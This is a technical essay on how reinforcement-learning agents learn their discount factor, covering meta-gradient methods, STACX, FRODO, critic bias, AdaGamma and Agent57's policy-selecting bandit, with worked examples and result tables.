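When γ′ is 1, the program therefore raises γ. The gradient for x is 0.405 × γ(1−γ) = 0.004, which Adam converts to a step of about 0.001 in x, moving γ from 0.99 to 0.99001. After about 270 such steps, γ passes the tipping point of 0.9923 and the agent's ordinary updates begin to favour the later reward.

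The top row is more surprising, because γ starts equal to γ′ and still falls. At 0.99 the sooner reward has the higher return, and a lower γ widens its lead, so each update moves the agent towards that reward faster. The lead is widest at γ ≈ 0.967, where 200γ⁹⁹ equals 10γ⁹, and γ would drift down towards that value. With an outer discount of 0.995, γ would instead rise past 0.995 towards 1. In both cases the agent ends up choosing the reward with the higher return under γ′. The outer discount therefore determines the agent's time preference in this example, and the learned γ only speeds up learning.

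### γ as an input to the networks

Whenever γ changes, the critic's learned values become out of date. In a game that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, each state is worth 100 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.995. Until the critic adjusts, its errors distort the policy's updates. The policy may also have specialised in the old returns.

Xu and colleagues therefore gave γ to the policy and the value function as an input. A small layer of learned weights turns γ into 16 numbers, which the program appends to the description of the state. The networks can then learn different values and policies for different discount factors, and adjust as soon as γ changes, but the function they must learn is somewhat harder.

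In an ablation with γ′ at 0.995, removing the input cut the median score from 267.9 to 183 per cent of human level. Learning γ without the input was therefore worse than keeping it fixed at 0.995, which gave the same agent a score of 211.9 per cent.

### Scores on 57 games

The Atari experiments use IMPALA, an actor-critic system in which a central learner trains on play from many copies of a game running in parallel. Xu and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of 57 games for 200 million frames, or about 50 million decisions. They report the median human-normalised score over the games, where random play scores 0 per cent and a human player scores 100 per cent.

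The agents played test games from human starts, which are positions sampled from human play, and from no-op starts, where the game begins after a random number of idle actions, as in training. Some agents also learned λ, which controls how much the return relies on observed rewards rather than the critic's estimates. The discount in each column is γ where γ was fixed and γ′ where the agent learned γ.

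| Learned settings | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | No-op starts, 0.99 | No-op starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

Learning γ raised the median score in every setting. With human starts, it rose from 144.4 to 233.2 per cent at a discount of 0.99, and from 211.9 to 267.9 per cent at 0.995. Learning λ alone made little difference and lowered the score with no-op starts.

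Xu and colleagues describe the improvement as 30 to 80 per cent. These figures fit the gain in percentage points, which ranges from about 30 to 89 if we use the better of the two γ-learning agents in each column. Relative to the baseline, these gains range from 12 to 61 per cent.

Raising the fixed discount by hand achieved much of the largest gains without a meta-gradient. Moving it from 0.99 to 0.995 added 67.5 points with human starts, about three quarters of what learning γ added at γ′ = 0.99. Compared with a baseline fixed at 0.995, learning γ alone added 56 points with human starts and only 18 with no-op starts.

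Xu and colleagues plot the path of γ for every game but do not describe a common pattern. Agents with γ′ = 0.99 scored far better than agents with γ fixed at 0.99, and with no-op starts they slightly outscored the agents with γ′ = 0.995. So either γ moved well away from 0.99 in many games, or changing it during training was useful in itself. We cannot tell which from the median scores. Zahavy and colleagues, whose later agent appears below, do describe the paths in words.

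### What the outer discount stands for

Xu and colleagues write that the fixed settings in the meta-objective should ideally be a good proxy for the agent's true objective. In practice, they recommend picking "reasonable values". To find a reasonable discount factor for Atari, they trained ordinary IMPALA agents at four fixed values.

| Fixed γ | Human starts | No-op starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 144.4% | 191.8% |
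| 0.995 | 211.9% | 257.1% |
| 0.998 | 208.5% | 210.7% |
| 0.999 | 114.9% | 153.0% |

The best value, 0.995, became the outer discount in their strongest agents. But the search measured how well IMPALA learns when trained with each discount, not how well each discount represents the designers' goal. Xu and colleagues judged agents by undiscounted scores, so their intended time preference was close to γ = 1, and by that standard 0.999 would be a more faithful outer discount than 0.995.

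The poor scores at 0.999 do not rule it out for that role either, because a meta-gradient agent could in principle train at a low γ while the program evaluates its updates at a high γ′. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they planned with a short horizon and evaluated the results on a held-out test at 0.99. Xu and colleagues did not report such an agent on Atari. They tried only 0.99 and 0.995 as outer discounts, so their experiments do not show whether a γ′ closer to the true objective would have produced better agents or just noisier meta-gradients.

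"Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning" uses γ′ = 1 in a small prediction task, whose ten steps alternate between a steady reward of 0.1 and a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The program learned a separate γ for each state and had to predict the undiscounted total. The learned γ was high in the states with steady rewards and low in those with random ones, where cutting the return short kept the noise from obscuring the small steady rewards. Half the learned discount factors were therefore low even though the objective did not discount later rewards, so a low learned γ is weak evidence about what the program is optimising. On Atari, separate discount factors for different states brought no significant benefit in early trials, and each agent learned a single γ.

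Xu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the outer discount could also span many episodes. Points in the next game would then count towards the value of decisions in this one, and an agent might gain by abandoning a poor game to start another. Designers who wanted the highest score per game would not want this. The meta-gradient cannot reveal the error, because it evaluates every value of γ using the given γ′.

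The results do not establish that the method improved the return it was designed to improve, because Xu and colleagues report undiscounted game scores, not returns discounted at γ′. A higher score can come with a lower discounted return, as in the choice between 1 and 2 points at γ′ = 0.99, though in most games better play probably raises both. The rise from 144.4 to 233.2 per cent is evidence that learning γ helps agents score points, but we can infer little from it about how closely they came to follow γ′.

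J′ as computed also differs from J′ as defined. Each stretch of play lasts 20 steps, just over a second of Atari time, and the agent's critic estimates the value of everything after that. The critic learns under the changing γ, and the next section examines the resulting bias.

### The self-tuning actor-critic

*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended the method from two settings to all the differentiable ones in IMPALA's loss. Its agent, STAC, learns γ, λ, the weights of the three parts of the loss, and a setting that controls how the agent corrects for data from a slightly older policy. A larger version, STACX, adds two auxiliary heads, which are extra outputs of the same network, each with its own policy, value function and learned discount factor. Only the main head chooses actions, and the auxiliary heads are there to improve the layers that all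 three share.

Xu and colleagues' outer objective contained only a policy term, whereas Zahavy and colleagues use the whole IMPALA loss, including the critic's prediction error, with fixed settings. They also add a penalty for large changes in the policy. They set the outer discount to 0.995 on Atari, a value taken from Xu and colleagues' search, and to 0.99 on simulated control tasks.

On 57 Atari games, with three runs per game, STACX reached a median of 364 per cent, compared with 243 per cent for IMPALA with the same fixed discount. Little of this gain can come from learning γ alone, because the median slipped from 243 to 240 per cent when Zahavy and colleagues had their agent tune only γ, without the extra network input. The original ablation found a much larger drop, but it used human starts, and Zahavy and colleagues suspect that differences between the two codebases also affected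 the results. When they restored the input and had the agent learn λ too, the median rose to 280.6 per cent, close to the original 287.6. Adding the input to STACX lowered its median from 364 to about 307 per cent, so they left it out.

Tang and Choromanski (2020), in *Online Hyper-parameter Tuning in Off-policy Learning via Evolutionary Strategies*, also found no significant gain from tuning TD3's discount factor, though they adapted settings by random variation and selection instead of meta-gradients. Learning γ can help, but the benefit depends on the agent and on what else it learns.

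In STACX, Zahavy and colleagues start all three discounts at 0.99. The main head's discount converges to 0.995, the value used in the outer loss, while those of the auxiliary heads often change during training and end up lower. The curves in the main text come from one run of the game James Bond, but Zahavy and colleagues say the pattern repeats across games. They add that the curves show that the discounts adapt, but not that this adaptation is what helps.

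Here γ converged to the outer discount γ′, whereas in the worked example it moved past γ′. The critic's prediction error may explain the difference. In a game that gives one point per step, a critic trained at γ = 0.99 predicts 100, while the outer loss, with γ′ = 0.995, uses a target of 200. The error shrinks as γ approaches γ′. The worked example had no critic, so nothing held γ near γ′. If this explanation is right, including the critic in the outer objective keeps the acting policy's discount closer to the value the engineers chose. The auxiliary heads can still use shorter horizons because the outer loss includes only the main head, and they can affect behaviour only through the shared layers.

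The choice of the outer discount γ′ therefore still matters. Zahavy and colleagues varied it for STACX on five games, and did the same with the ordinary discount of IMPALA. STACX did better in 72 per cent of the comparisons. On James Bond and Chopper Command, a lower discount hurt both agents, though it hurt STACX less. Varying the starting value of the learned discount between 0.99 and 0.999 had little effect. Training therefore did not depend much on where the learned discount started, but it could not fully compensate for a poor γ′. Zahavy and colleagues identify this dependence on the outer settings as a problem for future work.

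### Learning the whole target

Even with a learned γ, the return is still a discounted sum of rewards. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) removed that restriction with an algorithm named FRODO. It replaces the return with the output of a second neural network, the meta-network, which takes a stretch of play as input. FRODO trains the critic towards this output and also uses it to guide the policy. The meta-network's inputs include the rewards, the discount factors, the critic's estimates for the following states, and the probabilities of the chosen actions. It can combine them in almost any way, so it could weight a reward by its size or context as well as its delay.

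After five updates with the learned target, FRODO evaluates the agent using the standard IMPALA loss and an ordinary discounted return, and adjusts the meta-network by meta-gradient. The agent's own update therefore no longer uses γ as a fixed rule, but the outer objective still includes it.

Xu and colleagues tested FRODO on Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling pellet and receives its only reward at the end. They gave the meta-network just three steps of play at a time, too few to connect most moves with their outcome, but evaluated the agent on complete returns. FRODO learned to play perfectly, which requires some way of passing information back from later states, so in effect it discovered bootstrapping. An outer objective based on complete returns can therefore teach an agent to account for rewards that come after the short stretches of play on which it trains.

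On Atari, the unrestricted target was unstable. Xu and colleagues added a penalty that encourages successive targets to obey

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁,

which is the usual relation between successive discounted returns. On eight games, a modest penalty led to much faster learning and higher scores than no penalty, and a penalty ten times stronger worked significantly worse. The successful version is thus a compromise that pulls the target towards an ordinary discounted sum but lets it deviate.

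In the same eight games, Xu and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between the learned target and the standard return used in the outer loss. The difference was large and changed over time in every game except Pong. This measure does not distinguish a different weighting of delay from, say, a different correction for off-policy data. FRODO learned more slowly than IMPALA at first, but its median score over 57 games eventually overtook IMPALA's in runs of 16 billion frames, 80 times as long as those in the original meta-gradient experiments. Because the targets of such an agent no longer correspond to a single γ, finding out how patient it is would require offering it choices between sooner and later rewards.

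### Targets from the agent's own future

All these methods judge a setting after one or a few updates. In *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021) argue that this makes the meta-objective myopic, because it ignores how the setting affects later learning. Differentiating through many more updates would address this but takes a lot of computation, so they propose a method that needs less.

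The program makes K updates with the current settings and records the resulting weights. It then makes another L−1 updates, takes one gradient step on the agent's ordinary objective, and uses the final weights as a target. It adjusts the settings so that the first K updates would have brought the agent closer to that target. Because it treats the target as fixed, it never has to differentiate through the additional updates. Closeness can be measured as the distance between the two sets of weights, but Flennerhag and colleagues concentrate on the difference between the policies, and sometimes the value functions, that the weights produce.

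If L is 1, the target is a single step on the ordinary objective, and for a suitable step size, matching it in squared distance gives exactly the earlier, standard meta-gradient. With a larger L, the target also includes updates that use the current learned settings.

This affects what γ′ can control. Flennerhag and colleagues' Atari agent follows STACX and learns γ along with its other settings. The fixed objective, with its fixed discount γ′, enters the target only through the final step, while the L−1 updates before it use the learned γ. If γ has become too low, those updates carry the agent further in a direction that suits a short horizon, and the program then favours settings that get it there sooner. The final step counteracts this, but it is only one of L steps. Flennerhag and colleagues similarly describe the design as helping the agent reach future points on its own path faster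 while nudging that path towards better performance.

"Bootstrapped Meta-Learning" proves that bootstrapped updates can be guaranteed to improve the ordinary objective, and sometimes improve it more than standard meta-gradients do. The proof assumes exact gradients and small steps, and the guarantee holds only for suitable targets, which should align with the direction of steepest improvement. For targets several updates ahead, the paper relies on experiments, which show clear benefits. The method set a new record on Atari for agents that do not plan with a model of the game. That record is for game scores, so it does not show whether γ ended up closer to the designers' intentions or further away.

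### Learned update rules

FRODO still learns its target from scratch in each game and uses it inside a conventional actor-critic update. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) instead learns an entire update rule from a set of environments. The rule determines both what the agent predicts and how it learns from the predictions, whereas γ fixes much of both in conventional algorithms. Training produced an alternative to the value function and a form of bootstrapping, so the horizon of the predictions was also learned. A rule trained only on toy environments still achieved respectable scores on Atari games.

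A rule of this kind has no outer discount to compare with a learned γ inside the agent. Its horizon depends on which environments the program learned from, how long agents trained in them, and how the program measured their success. If that measure is a discounted return, its discount acts as γ′ for every agent that later uses the rule, even in tasks where the designers might have picked a different discount.

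*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, is the successor to this work. On its project page, the researchers report that the learned predictions identify important features of upcoming events "on moderate time-scales". These events include large rewards and changes in how random the agent's policy will be. This describes how far ahead the predictions look, and, as with OpenAI Five's plans, it need not match the weighting of rewards in the agent's training.

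## Why a learned discount factor can fall too low

A learned γ well below the outer discount γ′ can help, because a short horizon can cut off noise, as in Xu and colleagues' prediction task. But γ can also fall because the algorithm evaluates it poorly. The critic may discount at the wrong rate, or the selection criterion may be easiest to satisfy with a short horizon. Evaluating γ after only one or a few updates may also lower it, though the evidence for this is weaker.

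### A critic with the wrong discount

The outer objective relies on the agent's critic for everything beyond a short stretch of play. It needs values discounted at γ′, but the critic learned its values under the current γ. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, identified this mismatch. For one step of play, the policy-gradient term in the outer objective should be

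(r + γ′V(s′; γ′)) ∇log π(a|s),

where V(s′; γ′) is the value of the next state under γ′, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which the weights must move to make the chosen action more likely. The programs instead compute

(r + γ′V(s′; γ)) ∇log π(a|s).

The outer discount then covers only one step, and γ covers the rest. For example, an agent might choose between a reward of 1 after 10 steps and a reward of 2 after 100, with γ′ = 1 and γ = 0.99. The correct term gives these options values of 1 and 2, but the biased term gives them values of 0.99⁹ = 0.914 and 2 × 0.99⁹⁹ = 0.739, so the sooner reward scores higher. In the earlier worked example, this bias changes the meta-gradient from 0.405 to −0.071, which is almost the same as with an outer discount of 0.99. γ then falls to about 0.967, and the agent learns to take the smaller reward even though γ′ is 1. If γ had started above 0.9923, the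 critic would have ranked the rewards correctly and γ would have risen.

Observing more steps before using the critic's estimate reduces the error but may not remove it. With the 20-step stretches that Xu and colleagues used, the sooner reward counts in full and the later one is worth 2 × 0.99⁸⁰ = 0.895, which is still too little.

Bonnet and colleagues first tested the effect on Discounting Chain, a toy problem in which the best first action gives the highest return only over a long horizon. γ started at 0.95 and could move between 0.9 and 1.0, while γ′ was 1. They supplied exact values in place of a learned critic, so the only error in the values came from using the wrong discount. Over 10 random seeds, neither standard meta-gradients nor Flennerhag and colleagues' bootstrapped version raised γ, and the agents settled on the myopic policy. When the outer objective used values computed with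 γ′, both methods raised γ and solved the task.

Exact values are not available in most tasks, so the proposed remedy adds a second output head to the critic. This head learns values under γ′ by ordinary bootstrapping, and the outer objective uses only this head. The new head's gradients do not reach the layers the two heads share, so the original critic learns exactly as before.

The second test was the game Snake on a 6×6 grid, where the agent steers a growing snake towards apples without hitting its own body. γ started at 0.8, which gives a horizon of five steps, and γ′ was again 1. Both versions eventually reached the maximum return, but γ rose faster and the agent learned faster with the second head. The bias may have done less harm here because the outer objective used five observed steps before the critic's estimate, compared with one in Discounting Chain.

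To accentuate the bias, Bonnet and colleagues chose starting values for γ that were too low for these tasks. Their results show that the bias can trap γ, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. In Zahavy and colleagues' Atari agent, for example, γ rose to the outer discount. This may be because their outer loss included the critic's prediction error, which Bonnet and colleagues left out of theirs.

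An experimenter can measure the mismatch by averaging the advantages. An action's advantage is its value minus the average value of the actions in that state, so advantages should average zero. With the wrong critic, they average (γ′ − γ)V(s′; γ) instead. In a game that gives one point per step, with γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.995, that is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5. Normalizing each batch of advantages to average zero removes this offset without correcting the meta-gradient, as Bonnet and colleagues confirmed in single-seed runs of both tasks. For example, in the choice above, subtracting the same amount from 0.914 and 0.739 still leaves the sooner reward ahead.

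### Looking only a few updates ahead

Even with the right critic, a program that evaluates γ after one update may miss benefits that take longer to appear. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem for the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate reduces the random jitter in a network's weights, so the loss falls at once. It also slows progress in directions where the loss changes gradually, but that harm appears much later. Programs that evaluated learning rates over 100 updates set them several orders of magnitude too low and did far worse than a fixed rate tuned by hand.

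Wu and colleagues explained the bias using a model with a bowl-shaped loss and noisy gradients. If there is no noise, or if the bowl is equally steep in every direction, choosing the best learning rate for the next step is also best in the long run. The bias arises only when there is noise and the steepness is uneven, as in most neural-network training.

They did not test discount factors, but the analogy is plausible. Lowering γ also reduces noise at once, while a longer horizon helps only after the value of a distant reward has spread back through many updates. The closest experiments with γ suggest that a short look-ahead has a milder effect, mainly slowing learning. In *One Step at a Time*, Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021) repeated Xu and colleagues' ten-state prediction task, where γ should rise to 1 in half the states and fall to 0 in the others. All the discount factors started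 at 0.5, and averaging 256 meta-gradients at each step removed most of the noise. The discount factors converged faster when looking 5 or 10 updates ahead than when looking one ahead, and the researchers report no general tendency towards low values.

Without such averaging, looking further ahead makes the meta-gradient noisier. The next table gives their results for Snake on a 12×12 grid, where the maximum return is 143. The program learned γ along with three other settings, and γ and γ′ both started at 0.99. Returns are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. Noise is the standard deviation of the meta-gradient relative to that of the one-update version.

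| Updates ahead | Final return | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 (3) | – |
| 1 | 85 (28) | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 (15) | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 (7) | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 (9) | 23.5 |
| 3, mixed | 115 (2) | 1.7 |
| 5, mixed | 113 (12) | 2.6 |

The return peaks at three updates, while the noise keeps growing. Of the four learned settings, γ seemed to track performance most closely. It adapted slowly both when the look-ahead was too short and when the signal was too noisy. Three seeds are too few to be sure that three updates are better than one, because the one-update runs varied widely.

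The noise grows because the derivative passes through every extra update, which multiplies it by the matrix I + ∂f/∂θ. If each matrix stretches some direction by 20 per cent, nine of them stretch it about fivefold. The mixed versions average the meta-gradients for every look-ahead up to the maximum and give the nearer ones more weight. With three updates, the weights are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, so the method discounts later updates much as γ discounts later rewards. The variance fell about sevenfold. Bonnet and colleagues describe the cut as threefold, but their figures are standard deviations. All the versions that look more than one update ahead also need extra play, since the program discards every update after the first.

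Looking further ahead does not help when γ starts in the wrong place. In the choice between 1 and 2, a small rise in γ adds more to the value of the sooner reward than to that of the later one whenever γ is below 0.967. At γ = 0.95, with exact values and γ′ = 1, the meta-gradient is

0.25 × 0.025 × (200 × 0.95⁹⁹ − 10 × 0.95⁹) = −0.032,

so γ falls. Jumping to 0.995 would teach the agent to take the larger reward, but a gradient registers only the effect of small changes. More updates at the same γ would all push the agent the same way, so the sign would not change.

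Meta-gradients have other errors, but it is not known whether these raise or lower γ. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the average result of many noisy updates differs from the result of one average update. They also find an error in the second derivatives that standard software computes, which matters only when the program looks more than one update ahead. Correcting these derivatives improved rewards when they tested Xu and colleagues' method on eight Atari games. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, argue that such a correction adds bias, because it assumes an average update while real agents update from sampled data. The disagreement is partly about which quantity the meta-gradient should estimate.

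Vuorio and colleagues also examined how a learned setting changes the policy, which changes the data for later updates. Most methods ignore this effect. Accounting for it led to better solutions but noisier gradients. The one-update approximation remains common in practice because it needs little compute. *AMFT* (2025), for instance, uses it to balance imitation against exploration when training language models.

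### A criterion that favours short horizons

A program can also learn γ without an outer objective, by adjusting it to reduce the critic's own error. The temporal-difference error is the gap between the critic's target and its current estimate,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose V(s) is the best possible prediction of the target, and r and V(s′) vary independently. The remaining squared error and its derivative are

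E[δ²] = Var(r) + γ²Var(V(s′)),

dE[δ²]/dγ = 2γVar(V(s′)) ≥ 0.

Lowering γ therefore reduces the error wherever the next state's value is uncertain. If the reward has variance 1 and the next state's value has variance 100, the error is 99 at γ = 0.99, 82 at 0.9 and 1 at 0, where the critic predicts only the next reward. The calculation does not include how well the agent plays. The prediction error in Zahavy and colleagues' outer loss is safer because its target uses the fixed γ′, which the program cannot lower.

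Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *AdaGamma* while learning a separate discount for each state. They reasoned that the best compromise between noise and foresight differs from state to state, so they trained a small network to output γ(s), usually between 0.9 and 0.999. A reward's weight is then the product of the discounts of the states leading to it. They added the network to PPO and to soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic algorithm that also encourages varied actions.

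To avoid the collapse, they replaced the squared temporal-difference error with a return-consistency objective. It compares the one-step estimate with a return over several observed steps,

(r₀ + γ(s₀)V(s₁) − G)², where G = r₀ + γ̄r₁ + … + γ̄⁴r₄ + γ̄⁵V(s₅).

Here γ̄ is a reference discount, and the program treats G as fixed when it adjusts γ(s₀). In a game with one point per step, a critic accurate for γ̄ = 0.98 gives every state a value of 50, so G is also 50. Setting γ(s₀) to 0.98 gives exactly 50, while 0.9 gives 46, so a lower discount no longer automatically reduces the loss.

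Wang and colleagues compared the two objectives on a simulated robot that has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, training SAC for 300,000 steps with five seeds. They measured how much γ varied over 2,048 fixed states. They also removed three penalties, one at a time: one pulls γ towards a target value, one limits its variation between states, and one keeps it away from the ends of its range.

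| Objective | Penalties | Standard deviation of γ across states | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return consistency | All three | 0.0216 | 27.17 |
| Return consistency | No target penalty | 0.0215 | 26.88 |
| Return consistency | No variation penalty | 0.0217 | 27.46 |
| Return consistency | No boundary penalty | 0.0234 | 27.29 |
| Return consistency | None | 0.0238 | 27.20 |
| Squared error | All three | 0.0014 | 26.35 |
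| Squared error | None | 0.0000 | 26.09 |

With the squared error and all three penalties, γ was close to 0.911 in every state. Without the penalties, it fell to the minimum of 0.9 everywhere. With return consistency as the objective, γ averaged 0.971 and kept varying between states even without penalties, so the choice of objective prevented the collapse to the minimum.

Wang and colleagues also updated the critic on half of each batch and adjusted γ to reduce the squared error on the held-out half, but γ still fell to 0.9 in all three main tasks. Near rewards are easier to predict in new data too. Jiang and colleagues' held-out test worked much better because they scored every candidate at the designers' own discount.

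However, return consistency does not tie γ to the designers' horizon. In the main SAC experiments, the reference γ̄ moved towards the average learned γ after every five episodes, and the average γ on the robot task reached 0.9989, a horizon of about 900 steps. In the test above, which kept γ̄ fixed, the horizon was 34 steps. The main runs were also more than three times as long, so the moving reference may not explain the whole difference. The returns were similar, at 28.25 and 27.17.

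Wang and colleagues also tested the method outside simulation, using it for four weeks to recommend coupons on the JD Logistics platform. They split about a million users evenly between SAC with AdaGamma and standard SAC. AdaGamma consistently produced more orders per user from its recommendations, and they report that the gains were statistically significant. Spending on coupons as a share of sales differed by less than 0.1 per cent, so larger subsidies do not explain the result. They suggest that AdaGamma directed coupons to users for whom a longer horizon is more useful, but comparing orders cannot confirm this.

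### Telling a useful low γ from a mistaken one

The most direct check is to train agents at several fixed discounts and compare them by the measure the designers care about. Wang and colleagues' results allow this comparison for SAC on the robot task and on two simulated walkers, the two-legged Humanoid and the four-legged Ant. The agents in the last two rows learned γ, those in the first of these rows by the squared error on held-out data and those in the second by AdaGamma.

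| γ | Robot task | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.9 | 27.1 | 724 | 1,223 |
| Fixed, 0.95 | 27.9 | 3,280 | 3,237 |
| Fixed, 0.97 | 27.3 | 6,185 | 3,602 |
| Fixed, 0.98 | 28.0 | 6,346 | 3,761 |
| Fixed, 0.99 | 27.8 | 5,371 | 3,101 |
| Fixed, 0.999 | 25.9 | 5,576 | 918 |
| Learned, held-out error | 27.3 | 616 | 1,399 |
| Learned, AdaGamma | 28.3 | 6,908 | 4,130 |

On both walkers, a discount factor of 0.98 did better than the conventional 0.99, so a program that settled on 0.98 would have found a lower γ that helps learning. The held-out error led the program to 0.9 instead. Its agents scored about as badly as agents with γ fixed at 0.9, so the low discount factor alone can explain their poor scores.

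AdaGamma's average γ was 0.986 on Humanoid and 0.973 on Ant. Agents with γ fixed at those averages scored lower, at 5,830 and 3,462 respectively, so varying γ between states seems to have helped, although the Ant scores varied too much between seeds to be sure. The Ant average is also hard to interpret because it is just above 0.97, the minimum that Wang and colleagues set by hand for that task. The value of 0.9 reported for the held-out method is impossible under the same limit.

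An experimenter can also start γ at different values. If γ ends high from a high start and low from a low one, as in the choice between 1 and 2, the low result doesn't necessarily reflect anything useful about the task. Replacing the part suspected of lowering γ is a more specific test. If adding Bonnet and colleagues' second critic head raises both γ and the score, the original critic was probably causing the low γ.

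Collecting more experience before each update can help show why γ fell. Jiang and colleagues found that a short horizon becomes less useful as a protection against overfitting as data accumulate, so if overfitting is the reason, γ should rise. More data would not remove the incentive to lower γ under the squared temporal-difference error, because the next state's value would still vary randomly.

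Scores don't always show whether a learned discount factor has fallen too low. On the robot task, fixed discounts from 0.9 to 0.99 all gave returns between 27.1 and 28.0, with standard deviations of about 1, even though the horizon grew from 10 steps to 100. A γ that had collapsed by mistake would look harmless there until the agent had to choose between a sooner reward and a larger, later one.

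## Agents that choose among many discount factors: Agent57 and its successors

A program that adjusts a single γ has to work out whether a different value would be better. The alternative is to learn several policies at once, each with its own γ, and choose among them by their scores. Agent57, which DeepMind researchers built in 2020, does this with 32 policies. It was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. Its policies also differ in how much weight they give to exploration, so it may choose a policy for reasons other than the discount factor.

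### Never Give Up

Agent57 extends an earlier agent for games in which rewards are rare. In games like Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point, and an agent that acts at random may never earn it. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, therefore added a novelty reward to the game's own reward:

r = r(game) + β r(novelty).

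The agent calculates the novelty reward by comparing the current state with a memory of the states visited so far in the episode. The less the current state resembles them, the higher the reward. A multiplier between 1 and 5 raises the reward further for states that are still unfamiliar after earlier episodes. The novelty weight β sets how much the novelty reward counts relative to points in the game.

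An agent that always seeks novelty will sometimes pass up points, so Never Give Up learns 32 policies that weight novelty from 0 to 0.3. A single network represents them all, with the policy's number as an input. Each policy has its own discount factor, from 0.997 for the policy with no weight on novelty down to 0.99 for the one with the most. The values of 1−γ are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each policy's horizon is about 4 per cent longer than the next.

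*Never Give Up* explains this pairing. Novelty rewards are frequent and vary little in size, so a short horizon is enough to learn from them. For the policy that seeks only points, the researchers wanted to get as close as possible to optimizing the undiscounted return (γ = 1), and 0.997 was a compromise. Designers rarely state their intended time preference so plainly.

All the reported scores come from the policy with β = 0, which beat the human benchmark on 51 games. But on Montezuma's Revenge, the most exploratory policy scored higher, even though it had the shortest horizon and the researchers had not meant it to maximize points.

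### The 32 pairs in Agent57

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot et al., 2020) kept the family of 32 policies but raised the highest discount factor γ from 0.997 to 0.9999, which lengthened the longest horizon from 22 seconds of play to 11 minutes. The first eight policies have novelty weights β below 0.002 and discount factors between 0.997 and 0.9999, so they differ almost entirely in γ. Over the other 24, β rises to 0.3 while γ falls to 0.99.

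They also split the value function between two networks:

Q(s, a) = Q(game) + β Q(novelty).

One network learns from the game's rewards and the other from the novelty rewards, but both evaluate the policy that maximizes the sum. In theory this leads to the same values as a single network, but the two kinds of reward can differ greatly in size and noise, which makes a single network hard to train.

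Badia and colleagues illustrated the problem with a room of 15 by 15 squares containing one coin, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode when collected. The policy with β = 0 should go straight to the coin, while the most exploratory policy should avoid it and visit every other square. With a single network, the β = 0 policy failed to collect the coin more often as the researchers raised the largest novelty weight. Separate networks made that policy much more robust to the change. On a set of ten difficult Atari games, removing the separate networks from Agent57 lowered its performance by more than 20 per cent.

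### One decision by the bandit

Agent57 collects experience with 256 actors, which are copies of the agent that play in parallel. Before each episode, an actor uses a bandit algorithm to choose one of the 32 policies. Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly among options, called arms, whose payoffs are unknown. The bandit that selects the policy is called the meta-controller.

For each arm, the program looks at a window of recent episodes and computes

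m + 1/√n,

where m is the arm's average score in the window and n is the number of times the actor played it. The second term is a bonus for arms with little data. Half the time, the actor plays the arm with the highest total. Otherwise it picks an arm at random. The window lets the bandit forget old scores, which matters because the policies keep improving.

Suppose there were only three arms. The scores below are invented.

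| Arm | β | γ | Scores in the window | Average | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9999 | 900; 2,300 | 1,600 | 0.71 | 1,600.71 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.997 | 1,500; 1,600; 1,700; 1,800 | 1,650 | 0.50 | 1,650.50 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.99 | 400 | 400 | 1.00 | 401.00 |

Arm B has the highest total, so the actor plays it unless the random half of the rule applies. Suppose it does, and the actor draws arm A and scores 2,500. The average for A rises to 1,900, and A has the highest total for the next episode.

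The bonus makes no difference here because it never exceeds 1, while the averages are in the hundreds or thousands. It could matter in Pong, where the best possible score is 21. In most games, exploration depends on the random choices. Badia and colleagues give the window as 160 episodes in their text and 90 in their table of settings. The agent randomly picks each of the 32 arms an average of 2.5 times in a window of 160, or 1.4 times in a window of 90, so an arm's rating may depend on one or two lucky games.

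### Selection by undiscounted score

The bandit adds up the points from the whole episode without discounting them. If arm B earned its 1,650 points in the first minute and arm A earned its 1,900 after five minutes, the bandit would still rank A higher. With a discount factor of 0.997, A's points would be worth less than 0.003 in total at the start of the game, and B would rank far higher.

The selection criterion therefore matches the researchers' measure of success, the score. Because the bandit is updated only after an episode ends, it needs neither an outer discount nor a critic, unlike a meta-gradient method.

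Agent57 also doesn't have to change γ in small steps. In the choice between rewards of 1 and 2, small steps can trap a meta-gradient at a low γ. Most of Agent57's arms have discounts above the tipping point of 0.9923, and once one of them has learned to take the larger reward, the bandit receives a score of 2 from that arm and 1 from arms that take the smaller reward.

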